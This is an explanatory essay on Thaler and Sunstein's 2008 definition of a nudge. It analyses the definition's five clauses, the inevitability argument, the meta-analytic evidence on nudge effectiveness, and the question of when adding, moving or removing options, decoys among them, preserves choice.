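# The Thaler and Sunstein Definition of a Nudge: What It Requires, Where It Is Unclear, and Whether a Nudge Can Still Manipulate or Restrict

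## Where the definition comes from and what it says

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option but leaves them free to take another. A canteen nudges diners towards fruit by putting it where they will see it first, and an employer nudges new staff into a pension plan by enrolling them unless they decline. The word took on this technical sense in 2008 with *Nudge*, a bestselling book by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had been colleagues at the University of Chicago. Governments around the world took up the approach. Thaler won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences in 2017, and Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012. *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism* (Hansen, 2016) reports that the first editor Thaler and Sunstein approached suggested the name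 and then turned the book down.

Thaler and Sunstein meant their definition to pick out influences that respect people's freedom to choose. Critics argue that an influence can satisfy every condition in the definition and still manipulate people, or leave them with less choice in practice than they formally have. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on the definition's exact wording.

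### The ideas behind the definition

Thaler and Sunstein (2008), in *Nudge*, introduce the idea through a school cafeteria. Carolyn, who directs food services for a big city's schools, leaves the menus alone and varies only the display. Some schools put desserts at the front of the line and others at the back; some have the French fries at eye level, others the carrot sticks. Consumption of many items goes up or down by as much as a quarter. (Carolyn is fictional, and the figure is part of the story rather than a research result.)

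Carolyn's friends suggest five ways to use this power. She could arrange the food for the students' own good, arrange it at random, try to reproduce what the students would have picked anyway, favour the suppliers who pay the biggest bribes, or maximise profit. Thaler and Sunstein prefer the first. A random order would give students at some schools worse diets than students at others, for no reason. With the third option, there may be no independent choice to reproduce, because Carolyn has just learned that what the students choose depends on the order.

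Carolyn has to put the food somewhere, and where she puts it will affect what children eat. This makes her a choice architect, and choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. A doctor describing treatments to a patient is also a choice architect, as is a person who lays out a ballot paper. Similarly, the architect of a building has to put the bathrooms somewhere, and their location will affect which colleagues run into each other.

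The most common example in this literature is the default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Sunstein and Thaler (2003) describe several cases in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*. In one study of an American retirement savings plan, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent when workers were enrolled automatically unless they opted out. Car insurance in two neighbouring states provided a natural experiment. New Jersey's default policy had a low premium and no right to sue, while Pennsylvania's had a higher premium and a full right to sue. Drivers in both states could switch, but only about 20 percent of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right to sue, while 75 percent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. Different preferences are unlikely to explain such a large gap between neighbouring states.

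People tend to keep defaults for several reasons. Some read the default as advice, or as a sign of what most people do. Others mean to change it but never fill in the form. People also tend to value something more once they have it. And on an unfamiliar question, such as how risky a pension fund should be, many have no settled preference that would lead them to change the default.

None of this should happen if people chose the way economics textbooks have traditionally described. Thaler and Sunstein call the textbook creatures Econs and the rest of us Humans. Econs can be wrong about the future, but not in a systematic direction. They respond mainly to incentives, so they buy less candy if it is taxed but the same amount if it is moved to another shelf. Humans respond to both changes. They are more likely to agree to a risky operation when told that 90 of 100 patients are alive after five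 years than when told that 10 are dead, and doctors show the same pattern. Thaler and Sunstein count themselves as Humans. Their university once made a cheaper, pre-tax way of paying for parking the default. They suspect that if staff had needed to return a form to get it, many professors would have lost the form in their offices and would still be overpaying.

Thaler and Sunstein based a political doctrine, libertarian paternalism, on these findings. It holds that institutions may steer people towards their own good provided people stay free to choose otherwise. "Libertarian" here means only that the policy preserves liberty, and "paternalistic" means that it aims to make the choosers better off. As Hansen points out, Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be "measured as objectively as possible" in 2003, but by 2008 they had switched to better off "as judged by themselves", that is,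 by the choosers. The standard they mention in both years is the choice a person would make with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and no lapses of self-control.

### From "not blocked" to "easy and cheap to avoid"

Thaler and Sunstein introduced libertarian paternalism five years before they defined a nudge. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they consider a cafeteria that moves its desserts to a separate location, so that diners must get up again after the meal to fetch one. They accept this as libertarian as long as the desserts are "not hard to find, and no choice is forbidden". In a longer law review article from the same year, Sunstein and Thaler call libertarian paternalism a weak kind of paternalism because choices are "not blocked or fenced off".

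Taken alone, that formula does not limit how much trouble it may be to choose differently. Thaler and Sunstein describe the cost of exercising choice as a continuum, and they say that as a general rule people should be able to avoid the suggested option easily. But they treat low cost as a feature of a more cautious libertarian paternalism. On their account, a planner who is very sure of his judgment may impose "real costs" on those who disagree and still be a libertarian paternalist.

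Sunstein and Thaler give examples that place substantial conditions on opting out. An employer might enrol workers automatically and require a waiting period, perhaps with a visit to an adviser, before an opt-out takes effect. American law lets retiring workers waive the right to sue for age discrimination, but they must have 21 days to consider the waiver and seven more to change their minds. A model statute on dismissal lets an employer and employee agree to waive job protection if the employer agrees to severance pay of one month's salary per year of service. Sunstein and Thaler concede that this last rule is less libertarian than it might be, but they still count it as respecting freedom of choice.

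The 2008 book repeats, almost word for word, the sentence about choices that are not blocked or fenced off, but adds that they must not be "significantly burdened" either. The definition of a nudge follows on the next page. It has two conditions that the 2003 formula lacked, one about economic incentives and one about how easily people can avoid the intervention. Compulsory severance pay of a month's salary per year would fail the first condition, and a long compulsory wait before opting out would probably fail the second. The 2008 definition of a nudge is therefore narrower than the 2003 definition of libertarian paternalism, although Thaler and Sunstein recommend both and readers often treat the two terms as equivalent.

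Sunstein's later restatements are looser. Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, a short guide for policymakers, opens by contrasting nudges with mandates and bans, under the heading "Liberty-Preserving Approaches". Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, describes nudges as private or public initiatives that steer people but "allow them to go their own way". They must preserve freedom of choice and must not impose "significant material incentives". "Material" replaces "economic", which makes it easier to exclude a jail sentence, one of his examples of what is not a nudge. He declines to argue over definitions. In a footnote he quotes the 2008 text only through the words about economic incentives, leaving out the sentence that requires a nudge to be easy and cheap to avoid.

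That omission matters for an exit procedure that is free of charge but extremely tedious, which the 2008 definition excludes. Such a procedure imposes no material cost, so the 2018 wording, taken strictly, excludes it only if a tedious exit counts as a failure to preserve freedom of choice. Sunstein does not say whether it does. He presents the essay as a list of misconceptions, not a revision, so the fuller 2008 text is the better guide to what he and Thaler committed themselves to.

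In the preface to *Nudge: The Final Edition* (2021), Thaler and Sunstein admit that they had "not been much inclined to tinker with" the book. They describe the chapters that set out the basic framework as little changed apart from new examples, and they announce no new definition. They keep the example of Carolyn, but her experiment now changes consumption "noticeably" rather than by as much as 25 percent. The main conceptual addition is a chapter on sludge, their name for friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want. They also say that they do not reply systematically to their critics.

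### The five clauses

Taken apart, the 2008 definition comes to this:

1. A nudge is an "aspect of the choice architecture". It belongs to the way the options are arranged or presented.
2. It "alters people's behavior in a predictable way".
3. It does this "without forbidding any options". Fruit at eye level passes and a ban on junk food fails, to use the book's own pair of examples.
4. It also does this without "significantly changing their economic incentives", which excludes a heavy tax on sweets or a large subsidy for fruit.
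5. It "must be easy and cheap to avoid".

Clauses 3 and 4 state what a nudge must not do. Clause 5 is worded positively, but it also excludes influences that people can escape only with difficulty. Only clauses 1 and 2 explain what a nudge is, and they give little detail. Hansen credits the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch with noticing how little the explicit definition offers beyond its prohibitions. For the rest, readers have to rely on a few rules of thumb and the many examples scattered through the book.

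The definition consists mostly of exclusions, so it covers interventions that work in very different ways. Sunstein's 2018 list of nudges includes reminders, warnings, automatic enrolment and satellite navigation. A warning informs people, for example, while automatic enrolment relies on their doing nothing. None of the five clauses specifies how a nudge must work, but two pages after the definition Thaler and Sunstein add that a nudge is something Humans respond to and Econs would ignore. Some later authors have turned this remark into a rival definition. Congiu and Moscati (2021), in *A review of nudges*, count it as part of the original definition, alongside the conditions on options, incentives and avoidability.

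Clause 5 applies to all nudges, although it comes in a separate sentence about what counts as a "mere nudge" and could be read as allowing heavier nudges that are hard to avoid. A footnote in the same chapter supports the stricter reading. In it, Thaler and Sunstein grant that putting candy in an obscure spot makes it harder to choose, and that the extra effort is a kind of cost, but they reply that nudges count as such "only if any costs are low", without saying how low. The costs in clause 5 therefore include attention and effort as well as money. Congiu and Moscati complain that this limit on non-monetary costs sits outside the definition proper and leaves room for ambiguity. The complaint seems a little harsh, since the definition includes the word "easy" and effort is what makes a thing hard, but they are right that the definition sets no threshold.

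### Whose cost has to be low

A common paraphrase gets clause 5 wrong. According to one popular encyclopedia's entry on the book, a nudge "must require minimal intervention and must be cheap". This wording limits what the nudger, the party who designs the influence, may spend or do. The clause in the book requires that avoiding the nudge be cheap for the target, the person whose choice the nudger wants to change.

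An intervention does not have to be cheap to run to count as a nudge. People often recommend nudges because they are cheap to run, and Sunstein writes that policymakers have saved money with them, so it is easy to mistake low running cost for part of the definition.

A large, expensive intervention can still be a nudge. Suppose a government spends several years and hundreds of millions building a national system that enrols every worker in a pension plan. The system easily meets clause 5, because a worker who does not want the pension can click one button and no deduction ever leaves her pay. If the government adds no subsidy or penalty, the system meets the other clauses as well.

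Now suppose a small firm enrols its staff with one photocopied sheet, which costs the firm almost nothing to make. To get out, a worker has to ask for a second form by post, find a manager to sign it, and wait six weeks while the deductions continue. The opt-out cost, meaning the money, time, effort and attention a person must spend to get an option other than the favoured one, is considerable, so the scheme fails clause 5. It would have satisfied the 2003 formula because it forbids nothing. The paraphrase gives the wrong answer in both cases.

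Whether clause 5 concerns the person being nudged or the nudger's budget also matters ethically. The clause is meant to protect the person being nudged, and it supports the claim that she stays free to go her own way. If it limited the nudger's spending instead, it would protect taxpayers, and the definition would give no assurance of her freedom beyond the fact that the other options still exist.

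### Nudging without paternalism

The five clauses do not mention motive either. If a shopkeeper puts sweets at eye level because more sweets sell that way, the display is a nudge for the same reasons that Carolyn's carrot sticks are. It is part of the choice architecture and predictably raises sales, while the fruit is still in the shop, at the same price and within easy reach. It is not libertarian paternalism, because the shopkeeper is trying to benefit himself, not his customers.

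Hansen complains that confusion between nudging and libertarian paternalism is widespread. Writers say that supermarkets and restaurants nudge their customers all the time, yet they also treat nudging and libertarian paternalism as the same thing, though supermarket managers are hardly libertarian paternalists. He quotes *Why Nudge?* (2014), in which Sunstein says he will use "soft paternalism" and "nudges" interchangeably. The 2008 text also makes the two easy to confuse. Just before the definition, it describes how libertarian paternalists try to move people in directions that will improve their lives, and the passage ends with "They nudge." This doesn't imply that everyone who nudges is a libertarian paternalist.

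Thaler and Sunstein's examples show that a nudge need not aim to benefit the person nudged. Two of Carolyn's five options, arranging the food to attract bribes or to raise profits, would use the same method as the benevolent one. Another example is the image of a fly etched into the urinals at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which gave men something to aim at and cut spillage by 80 percent in trials by the airport's staff. The chief beneficiaries are presumably the cleaners and the next visitor. In 2003 Sunstein and Thaler called steering people for the sake of others "libertarian benevolence" and suggested a scheme in which workers would commit part of their future pay rises to charity.

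Some nudgers do not act in the interest of the people they nudge. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, mention menu designers who use bold type for dishes that are profitable or about to spoil, and say that "malevolent nudgers" such as pushy mortgage brokers can do devastating harm. They also distinguish helpful defaults, such as a software company preselecting the simple installation that suits most users, from self-serving ones, such as preselecting promotional email.

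Congiu and Moscati sort nudges by who benefits: the target (pro-self), other people (pro-social), or both the retailer and the customer (commercial). The shopkeeper's display of sweets is therefore a commercial nudge only if his customers are glad of the sweets afterwards. If they aren't, the display has no obvious place in the scheme, though it is still a nudge by the 2008 definition. Automatic renewal of magazine subscriptions raises the same problem. It is a nudge if cancelling is easy and cheap, but Thaler, Sunstein and Balz observe that many people will keep subscribing for a long time to magazines they do not read.

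## Altering behaviour predictably: accidental influences and nudges that fail

Clause 2 requires a nudge to alter people's behaviour in a predictable way. It leaves open whether anyone has to be doing the altering, and whether an attempt that changes nobody's behaviour still counts as a nudge.

### Does a nudge need a nudger?

Suppose cafeteria staff happen to put fruit at eye level, without considering the effect on diners, and more people take it. This is a nudge under the literal 2008 definition, because the fruit's position is an "aspect of the choice architecture" and none of the five clauses mentions a designer. Thaler and Sunstein also call a nudge "any factor" that influences Humans but not Econs, which doesn't require a designer either. But their sentence about avoidability refers to "the intervention", and an intervention requires someone to intervene. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015),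 in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, conclude that the idea has had a "dual nature" from the start.

Many later authors, including Sunstein, who wrote of "initiatives" in 2018, prefer to define a nudge as an intervention. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff do so because this includes the nudger's intention, which they consider morally relevant. Pawińska (2026), in *Nudge Without Evidence*, treats deliberate planning as the first and fundamental component of the definition, although the 2008 text she quotes does not mention planning. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, give the more practical reason that people will confuse a psychological mechanism with somebody's use of it if one word covers both. The two are easy to distinguish in the cafeteria, where the eye-level shelf is a factor that influences choice and Carolyn's decision to put fruit on it is an intervention.

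This would be a quibble if Thaler and Sunstein had not rested so much on the claim that nobody can avoid nudging.

### The inevitability argument

Thaler and Sunstein call many objections to nudging "a literal nonstarter", on the ground that every setting influences the people who choose in it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every choice reaches the chooser in some presentation. A form, for instance, has to treat an unticked box in one way or another.
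2. Every presentation influences what people choose.
3. So whoever is responsible for the presentation will influence people's choices, whatever she does.
4. So she cannot avoid nudging, and she had best nudge people towards what is good for them.

Sunstein applies this to governments. He argues that a government with offices and websites will nudge, and that a state that enforces contracts has to set default rules for them. He concludes that "do not nudge!" is pointless advice to anyone but an anarchist. He makes the same point in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, where he writes that "You cannot wish nudging away."

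Step 1 is hard to deny, but step 2 is too strong, because people can sometimes overcome the influence of a presentation. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell pointed out in 2005 that asking people for their reasons can reduce the effect of describing an outcome as a gain or a loss. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, reply with the case of Jeff, a high school senior whose cafeteria puts up posters about how displays affect food choices. Jeff reads them and thinks about his lunch for a few days. Then exams and his social life occupy him, he stops noticing the posters, and the display influences him again. Nobody has enough attention to reflect on every choice, so any given display will probably influence some of the people who pass it, which is all the argument needs.

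The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. If a nudge is any aspect of the setting, influencing people through a presentation is close to nudging them, but not quite the same. Ivanković and Moles note that Carolyn could move the desserts so far away that diners could no longer easily resist the influence, and she would then be influencing them without nudging them. If a nudge is an intervention, step 4 does not follow at all, because the staff who put the fruit at eye level by accident have influenced the diners without nudging them.

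Hausman and Welch, and separately Grüne-Yanoff, think the difference between designed and accidental influence matters morally. The objection, as Ivanković and Moles report it, is that only designed influence gives one person power over another. A government may be unable to stop its forms and buildings from affecting people, but it can decline to use them to improve people's welfare. Grüne-Yanoff argues that a government that declines is not acting paternalistically in this respect. So critics can still object that deliberate steering is manipulative and disrespectful, the complaints the inevitability argument was supposed to dismiss.

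Sunstein concedes that some nudging is optional, since a government can decide whether to warn people about smoking or distracted driving, and that someone who distrusts officials enough might want as little of it as possible. He replies that private firms nudge too, sometimes to exploit people's mistakes, and that people can refuse a government's nudge if the government gets it wrong. These may be good reasons to allow optional nudging, but they don't show that nudging is inevitable. Mongin and Cozic remark that Sunstein can sound paradoxical when he calls nudges inevitable while defining them as interventions. They suggest that he could appeal to the countless past interventions that have shaped the conditions in which people now choose. This would help him show that somebody's earlier nudge is usually affecting people's choices, but not that officials have to add new ones.

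Ivanković and Moles offer a narrower version of the argument, which depends on what the choice architect knows. They distinguish controlling a display from controlling its effects, which requires being able to predict them. Their Carolyn can predict what diners will take under each layout, including the one she inherits, so she knowingly picks the effects of whichever layout she chooses. Naïve Bill, who has spent a week in "Heuristics School", knows the effect of only one arrangement and could have refrained from using it. A customer who resents being steered therefore has a complaint against Bill that he does not have against Carolyn.

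Expertise excuses Carolyn, odd as that may seem, though she is still responsible for which layout she chooses. A sequel to the story makes the reasoning clearer. Carolyn loses her job after customers protest, and the remaining staff, who lack her expertise, accidentally reproduce her layout almost exactly. Her successor, James, is as expert as she was. He sees what the layout will do and is happy to leave it alone. It is hard to see why the customer should have a better complaint against Carolyn than against James.

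A critic could answer that cafeterias should not employ experts like Carolyn and James, or should arrange the food at random. Ivanković and Moles accept that this would remove the inevitability in principle, but they doubt that it is practical, since behavioural knowledge is spreading and nobody knows what it would mean to randomise the layout of a park. They also claim less than Thaler and Sunstein did. Their argument shows that a layout deserves no special credit for being left untouched, but it does not show that Carolyn should promote health rather than profit. It applies only where somebody can reliably predict the effects, and whether anyone can is partly an empirical matter.

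### Nudges that change nothing

Under the definition, a nudge "alters" behaviour, so on a literal reading, a tax office that sends late payers a reminder has not nudged them if they pay no sooner than before.

On this reading, an intervention must change behaviour to be a nudge, so every nudge works by definition. Suppose ten tax offices each try a different letter and two of the letters raise payments. Only those two letters would be nudges, so the success rate for nudges would be 100 percent, as it would be if only one letter had worked. That rate would not help an eleventh office decide whether to send a letter. The definition would also bias any review of the evidence, because a reviewer who applied it strictly would exclude the eight failures before calculating an average.

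In practice, researchers do not apply the predictability requirement so strictly. The blog post *How effective is nudging? #2* checks individual entries in a large meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) and finds a default whose effect was 0.0002 standard deviations, or practically nothing. The meta-analysts still counted it as a nudge, presumably because people generally call defaults nudges.

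The clause can be read in at least two ways that don't require an actual effect. One is that a nudge is an attempt to alter behaviour. This suits experiments, where researchers have to decide what they are testing before they see the results, and it fits Sunstein's description of nudges as initiatives. A reminder that fails is still a nudge on this reading. But the reading ignores the word "predictable", so a hopeless scheme qualifies as easily as a promising one. It also excludes the accidental fruit display.

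The other is to say that a nudge is an influence that tends to alter behaviour in certain kinds of circumstances. It is still a nudge when it fails, just as a sleeping pill is still a sleeping pill on a night when it doesn't work. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff's phrase "predictably behaviour-steering" seems closest to this, although they also require an aim. The tendency reading fits the 2008 text best, because it makes predictability part of the definition while allowing for both accidental nudges and nudges that fail. Its drawback is that somebody has to find out what the tendency is, and for whom. A reminder might work on people who forgot to pay but not on people who have no money.

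On any of these readings, the prediction concerns a group. Ivanković and Moles give the example of a casino designer, who can expect most gamblers to leave with less money than they brought but can't say whether a particular woman will pull the lever on a slot machine. The clause also doesn't require people to move in the direction the nudger wants. In another of their examples, Carolyn wants to promote a vegan dish among meat eaters. She expects that putting it in the most prominent spot would provoke them into choosing something else, so she uses the second most prominent. If she had used the most prominent spot and they had reacted as she expected, the display would have altered their behaviour predictably but defeated her purpose.

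### How well anyone can predict the effects

For a while the published evidence for nudges looked encouraging. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effect sizes from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That would be about six and a half points on an IQ scale, a comparison that Dung (2025) quotes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*. The average fell to 0.31 when they corrected for a moderate amount of publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more often than others.

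Critics thought the publication bias was severe. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over several statistical models of how results come to be published, and estimated an effect of only 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a single model of selective publication and estimated an effect of roughly zero. Mertens and colleagues replied but, according to Dung, disputed none of the substantive objections.

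DellaVigna and Linos, also in 2022, had a way round the problem. They obtained the results of every trial that two of the largest nudge units in the United States had run, 126 randomised trials in all, so no failures were missing. The average nudge in these trials changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in the academic studies they used for comparison. The nudge units' trials had about 10,000 participants on average and the academic ones 484. With so few people, a typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more, and if journals prefer significant results, the small trials that they print will tend to be the ones with large estimates. (Pawińska attributes the gap partly to smaller groups in the government trials, which gets the sizes the wrong way round.)

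A single odd study can also change the academic average a good deal. The research-methods blog Data Colada examined one in which telling shoppers that organic and regular bananas cost the same raised the organic share from 25 to 76 percent. The experimenters had not assigned shoppers to the control group at random. Without that paper, the academic average drops from 8.7 points to 6.4.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that the average effect is small. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a review of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. It found a small positive effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias, and no reliable way to identify the settings where nudges work. Most of the meta-analyses were of low or critically low quality, so the review is weak evidence either way. Another 2025 review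 of meta-analyses, by Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig, reports a corrected average of 0.063, but it covers incentives as well as nudges, according to the abstract in New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied Maier and colleagues' method to 144 estimates of how much behavioural interventions without incentives increase environmentally friendly behaviour. They concluded that such interventions are unlikely, on average, to do much for the climate, though some might.

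*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (September 2026) reanalyses the data of Mertens and colleagues to account for p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. It estimates that p-hacking offset 54 percent of the bias from selective publication. This could happen, for example, if researchers adjust modest results until they are just significant, and journals then publish modest estimates where they would otherwise have published only large ones. If the estimate is right, the average published effect is still too high, but by less than it would have been with selective publication alone.

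Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) goes further and disputes what the near-zero averages mean. The models behind them assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, yet 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive. Under these models, the mismatch means that a great many negative results went unpublished. It is also possible that most nudges have small positive effects, a few have large ones, and backfires are rare. The data alone cannot settle which explanation is true. The post uses a method that does not assume a bell curve and estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

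That is a fair objection to anyone who reads "zero on average" as "nudges never do anything". But the figure of 0.37 leaves out the nudges that went the wrong way, much as the literal reading of clause 2 leaves out the letters that failed. It estimates the size of the effect when a study finds that a nudge worked in the intended direction, and a policymaker with an untested nudge does not yet know whether it will work.

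For clause 2, the variation between nudges matters more than the average. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* reviews nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their treatment. Across 37 studies, the nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 4.17 on average, with a 95 percent interval from 2.77 to 6.26. The expected range for a new study's result was much wider, from 0.37 to 46.74, so the next nudge of this type might cut the odds by more than half or multiply them by more than forty. The underlying studies were also weak, and the reviewers rated none of the randomised trials as having a low risk of bias.

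In a 2025 review, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about nudges in general. A nudge that is highly effective in some conditions may do nothing or backfire in others, and they find that researchers and practitioners cannot reliably predict which will happen. Pawińska lists some of the reasons. Published descriptions of interventions are often too vague to copy, what works in a small trial may not work across a country, and researchers have little incentive to report that a scheme backfired.

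On the tendency reading, then, many interventions that people call nudges have not been shown to satisfy clause 2. Some clearly do satisfy it, such as automatic pension enrolment, which has moved a large share of workers in the expected direction. But a new poster or letter may be only a candidate nudge until somebody has tested it on the people it is meant for.

Dung argues that nudges with weak effects are no less worrying, even if they interfere with fewer people, because they bring fewer benefits while the moral reasons against them do not shrink to the same degree. For example, a government that steers its citizens without telling them is no more open about it when only one in a hundred responds. His argument seems right about secrecy, but it is less convincing for the complaint that nudges make people act against their real desires, because a nudge that changes nobody's action does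 not make anyone do that.

The evidence also limits the argument that Ivanković and Moles defend. They require only a "fairly good idea" of how a group will respond, and they say that defaults and cafeterias fit best. An official drafting an untested letter usually knows less than that. She is closer to Naïve Bill than to Carolyn, and cannot justify the letter by saying that she had to choose between effects she could foresee.

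## Forbidding no options: what may be added, moved or removed

Under clause 3, a nudge may not forbid any options. An outright ban breaks this clause, but many other changes to a menu are harder to classify. A canteen might add a dish, stop stocking one, or move the sweets to a kiosk across the road. The clause includes no rule for deciding when an option has been removed.

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, says that a nudger preserves the target's choice set when it is "unaltered or expanded" compared with a baseline, the target's situation before the nudger tried to influence her. If S is the set of options she had then and S′ the set she has now, everything in S must also be in S′. A canteen that replaces one cake with three salads does not preserve the choice set, even though its menu is longer, because it has removed the cake.

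Saghai regards this condition as necessary but not sufficient for preserving freedom of choice. A person can keep all her options and still be unable to resist a push towards one of them.

### Compared with what?

Saghai needs a baseline because nobody has unlimited options. He quotes the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote that we "always choose from among a limited set of options", and adds that other people's actions constantly affect which options we have. If a nudge had to leave diners with every dish they might want, no canteen could nudge anyone. The condition therefore requires only that the nudger not take away an option the target already had.

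Whether an intervention counts as forbidding an option depends on the starting point it is compared with. Suppose two canteens have the same menu, without dessert. One opened this morning and has never served dessert. The other served it until last week, when the manager withdrew it for the sake of the diners' health. Diners in both canteens now have the same options, but only the second canteen's manager has taken one away.

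That manager has not forbidden anything in the ordinary sense, since diners may still bring a pudding from home. Saghai's condition is stricter here than the literal wording. He classifies "choice elimination" as a "fully controlling" influence, alongside threats and physical force. That seems severe for the removal of a pudding, although diners can't buy a pudding the canteen doesn't sell, however much willpower they have.

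In another kind of case the condition is too lenient. Suppose a tobacco company is about to launch a new flavour of cigarette, and the government bans it the day before it reaches the shops. Smokers have the same options after the ban as before it, so the ban preserves their choice set by Saghai's definition, even though it forbids an option. To exclude the ban, one has to compare the smokers' options with those they would have had if the government had done nothing. That comparison fits clause 3 better, but it requires some guesswork about what would have happened.

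### When is it still the same option?

Whether an option has disappeared depends on what counts as an option. Mongin and Cozic propose to define options physically, rather than as the chooser perceives them. They think this gives clause 3 more force and separates it from clause 4, which then covers non-physical features such as price. Under this definition, if a shop doubles the price of a chocolate bar, the bar is still the same option but with a different incentive.

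This still doesn't tell us how much of the physical situation belongs to the option. Suppose a canteen keeps its sweets on a middle shelf and then moves them. Whether diners keep all their options depends on how one describes what they could do before:

| Where the sweets go | Eating sweets today | Buying sweets in this canteen | Taking sweets off a shelf oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye level | Kept | Kept | Kept |
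| A high shelf | Kept | Kept | Kept by those who can reach |
| Behind the counter | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Another building | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The broadest description of the option would allow almost any change, even moving the sweets to the next town, as long as the diner could get there that day. A very narrow one, such as "taking sweets from the middle shelf", would make every rearrangement, including Carolyn's, count as removing an option. "Buying sweets in this canteen" is closer to the way people talk about a menu, but it gives too much weight to whether the sweets are inside the canteen, since a kiosk next door may be nearer than the far end of a large canteen. The diner presumably cares how much trouble it is to get the sweets, and clause 5 deals with that better than clause 3 does.

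The condition also has to apply person by person, because the high shelf may remove an option for a diner in a wheelchair but leave it open to everyone else.

Writers disagree about whether keeping a product behind the counter can be a nudge. Hansen says that keeping sweets there is not a nudge, and asks what objective difference separates it from placing them at eye height. Sunstein (2014), in *Was Mayor Bloomberg a Nanny?*, considers a New York proposal to stop most shops displaying cigarettes, which they could still sell out of sight. He calls this "a genuine nudge". It is hard to see how both can be right unless asking for sweets is much more trouble than asking for cigarettes. Although the proposal would have forbidden those shopkeepers to display cigarettes, Sunstein can still call it a nudge because it was meant to influence smokers, who could still buy them.

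### Adding an option

The 2008 definition does not mention added options, and Saghai's condition allows all of them. Hansen thinks only some additions are nudges. In his first example, which borrows two characters from *The Simpsons*, Marge wants Homer to stop eating cake. Homer would rather eat the cake than leave it, but Marge knows he likes sandwiches even more. She serves a pile of them, and he eats those instead.

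Marge has altered Homer's behaviour predictably without forbidding the cake or changing its price, and he can easily ignore the sandwiches. This is a nudge if the five clauses are read literally. Hansen says it isn't one, because Homer has taken the option he likes best. An Econ with the same tastes would have done the same, and Thaler and Sunstein wrote that Econs ignore nudges. Mongin and Cozic likewise point out that a person may have good reason to change her mind when she is given more options. Whether the sandwiches are a nudge therefore depends on whether the remark about Econs is part of the definition.

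Hansen's other example is a shop that sells laptops. A customer first sees only A and B, and then the shop adds either C or D:

| Laptop | Price | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 300 GB |
| B | $300 | 200 GB |
| C | $450 | 250 GB |
| D | $350 | 150 GB |

A customer choosing between A and B has to trade storage against price. C costs more than A and stores less, so nobody who cares only about price and storage should buy it. But C makes A look better, because A beats C on both counts while B beats C only on price. Hansen expects more customers to choose A when C is also offered. D does the same for B. Psychologists call C and D decoys, and they call the shift towards the option that beats the decoy on both counts the attraction effect.

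An Econ would not respond to a decoy. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* gives two principles that such a response can violate. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Regularity, a weaker principle, requires only that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose 100 customers split evenly between A and B, but after C is added, 58 choose A, 40 choose B and 2 choose C. The odds of A against B have risen from 1 to 1.45, which violates independence, and A's share has risen from 50 to 58 percent, which violates regularity. If the new split were 48, 40 and 12, only independence would be violated, because the odds would still have changed but neither A nor B would have gained customers.

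Removing a decoy should have the opposite effect. An Econ who prefers A to both B and C will still buy A after the shop withdraws C, but some Humans will switch back to B. Hansen concludes that withdrawing C is a nudge, just as adding it was.

### How well decoys work

The argument depends on people responding to decoys, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Dozens of experiments had found the attraction effect, but *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) pointed out that most of them described every feature of a product with a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran 19 studies in which people could see, taste or recognise at least some of what they were choosing, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one study, adding a decoy brand called Duck Fart Spring Water backfired, cutting the share of people who chose Volvic from 70 to 52 percent.

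They then used gambles to test the effect of numbers directly. A decoy raised the share of people choosing the riskier gamble from 14 to 28 percent in one study and from 21 to 37 percent in another when the chances of winning were stated as percentages. The decoy made almost no difference when the same chances were shown as the shaded part of a wheel.

Later work suggests that the decoy effect is real but depends on the setting. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people on six consumer products and found a robust effect, though its strength varied with the order of the options and with whether the display used numbers or graphs. This doesn't contradict what Frederick and colleagues found with photographs and drinks, because a graph still reduces a product to a couple of scores. A meta-analysis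 of 23 papers, *Where are the context effects?*, found that decoys reliably change how often people choose one original option over the other, but only weakly raise the favoured option's share of all choices. Parrish and Beran (2014), in *Rhesus Monkeys Fall for the Decoy Effect in a Perceptual Discrimination Task*, reported the effect in monkeys, but Ibarra and Suri found no reliable effect in a preregistered test of perceptual decoys in 2025.

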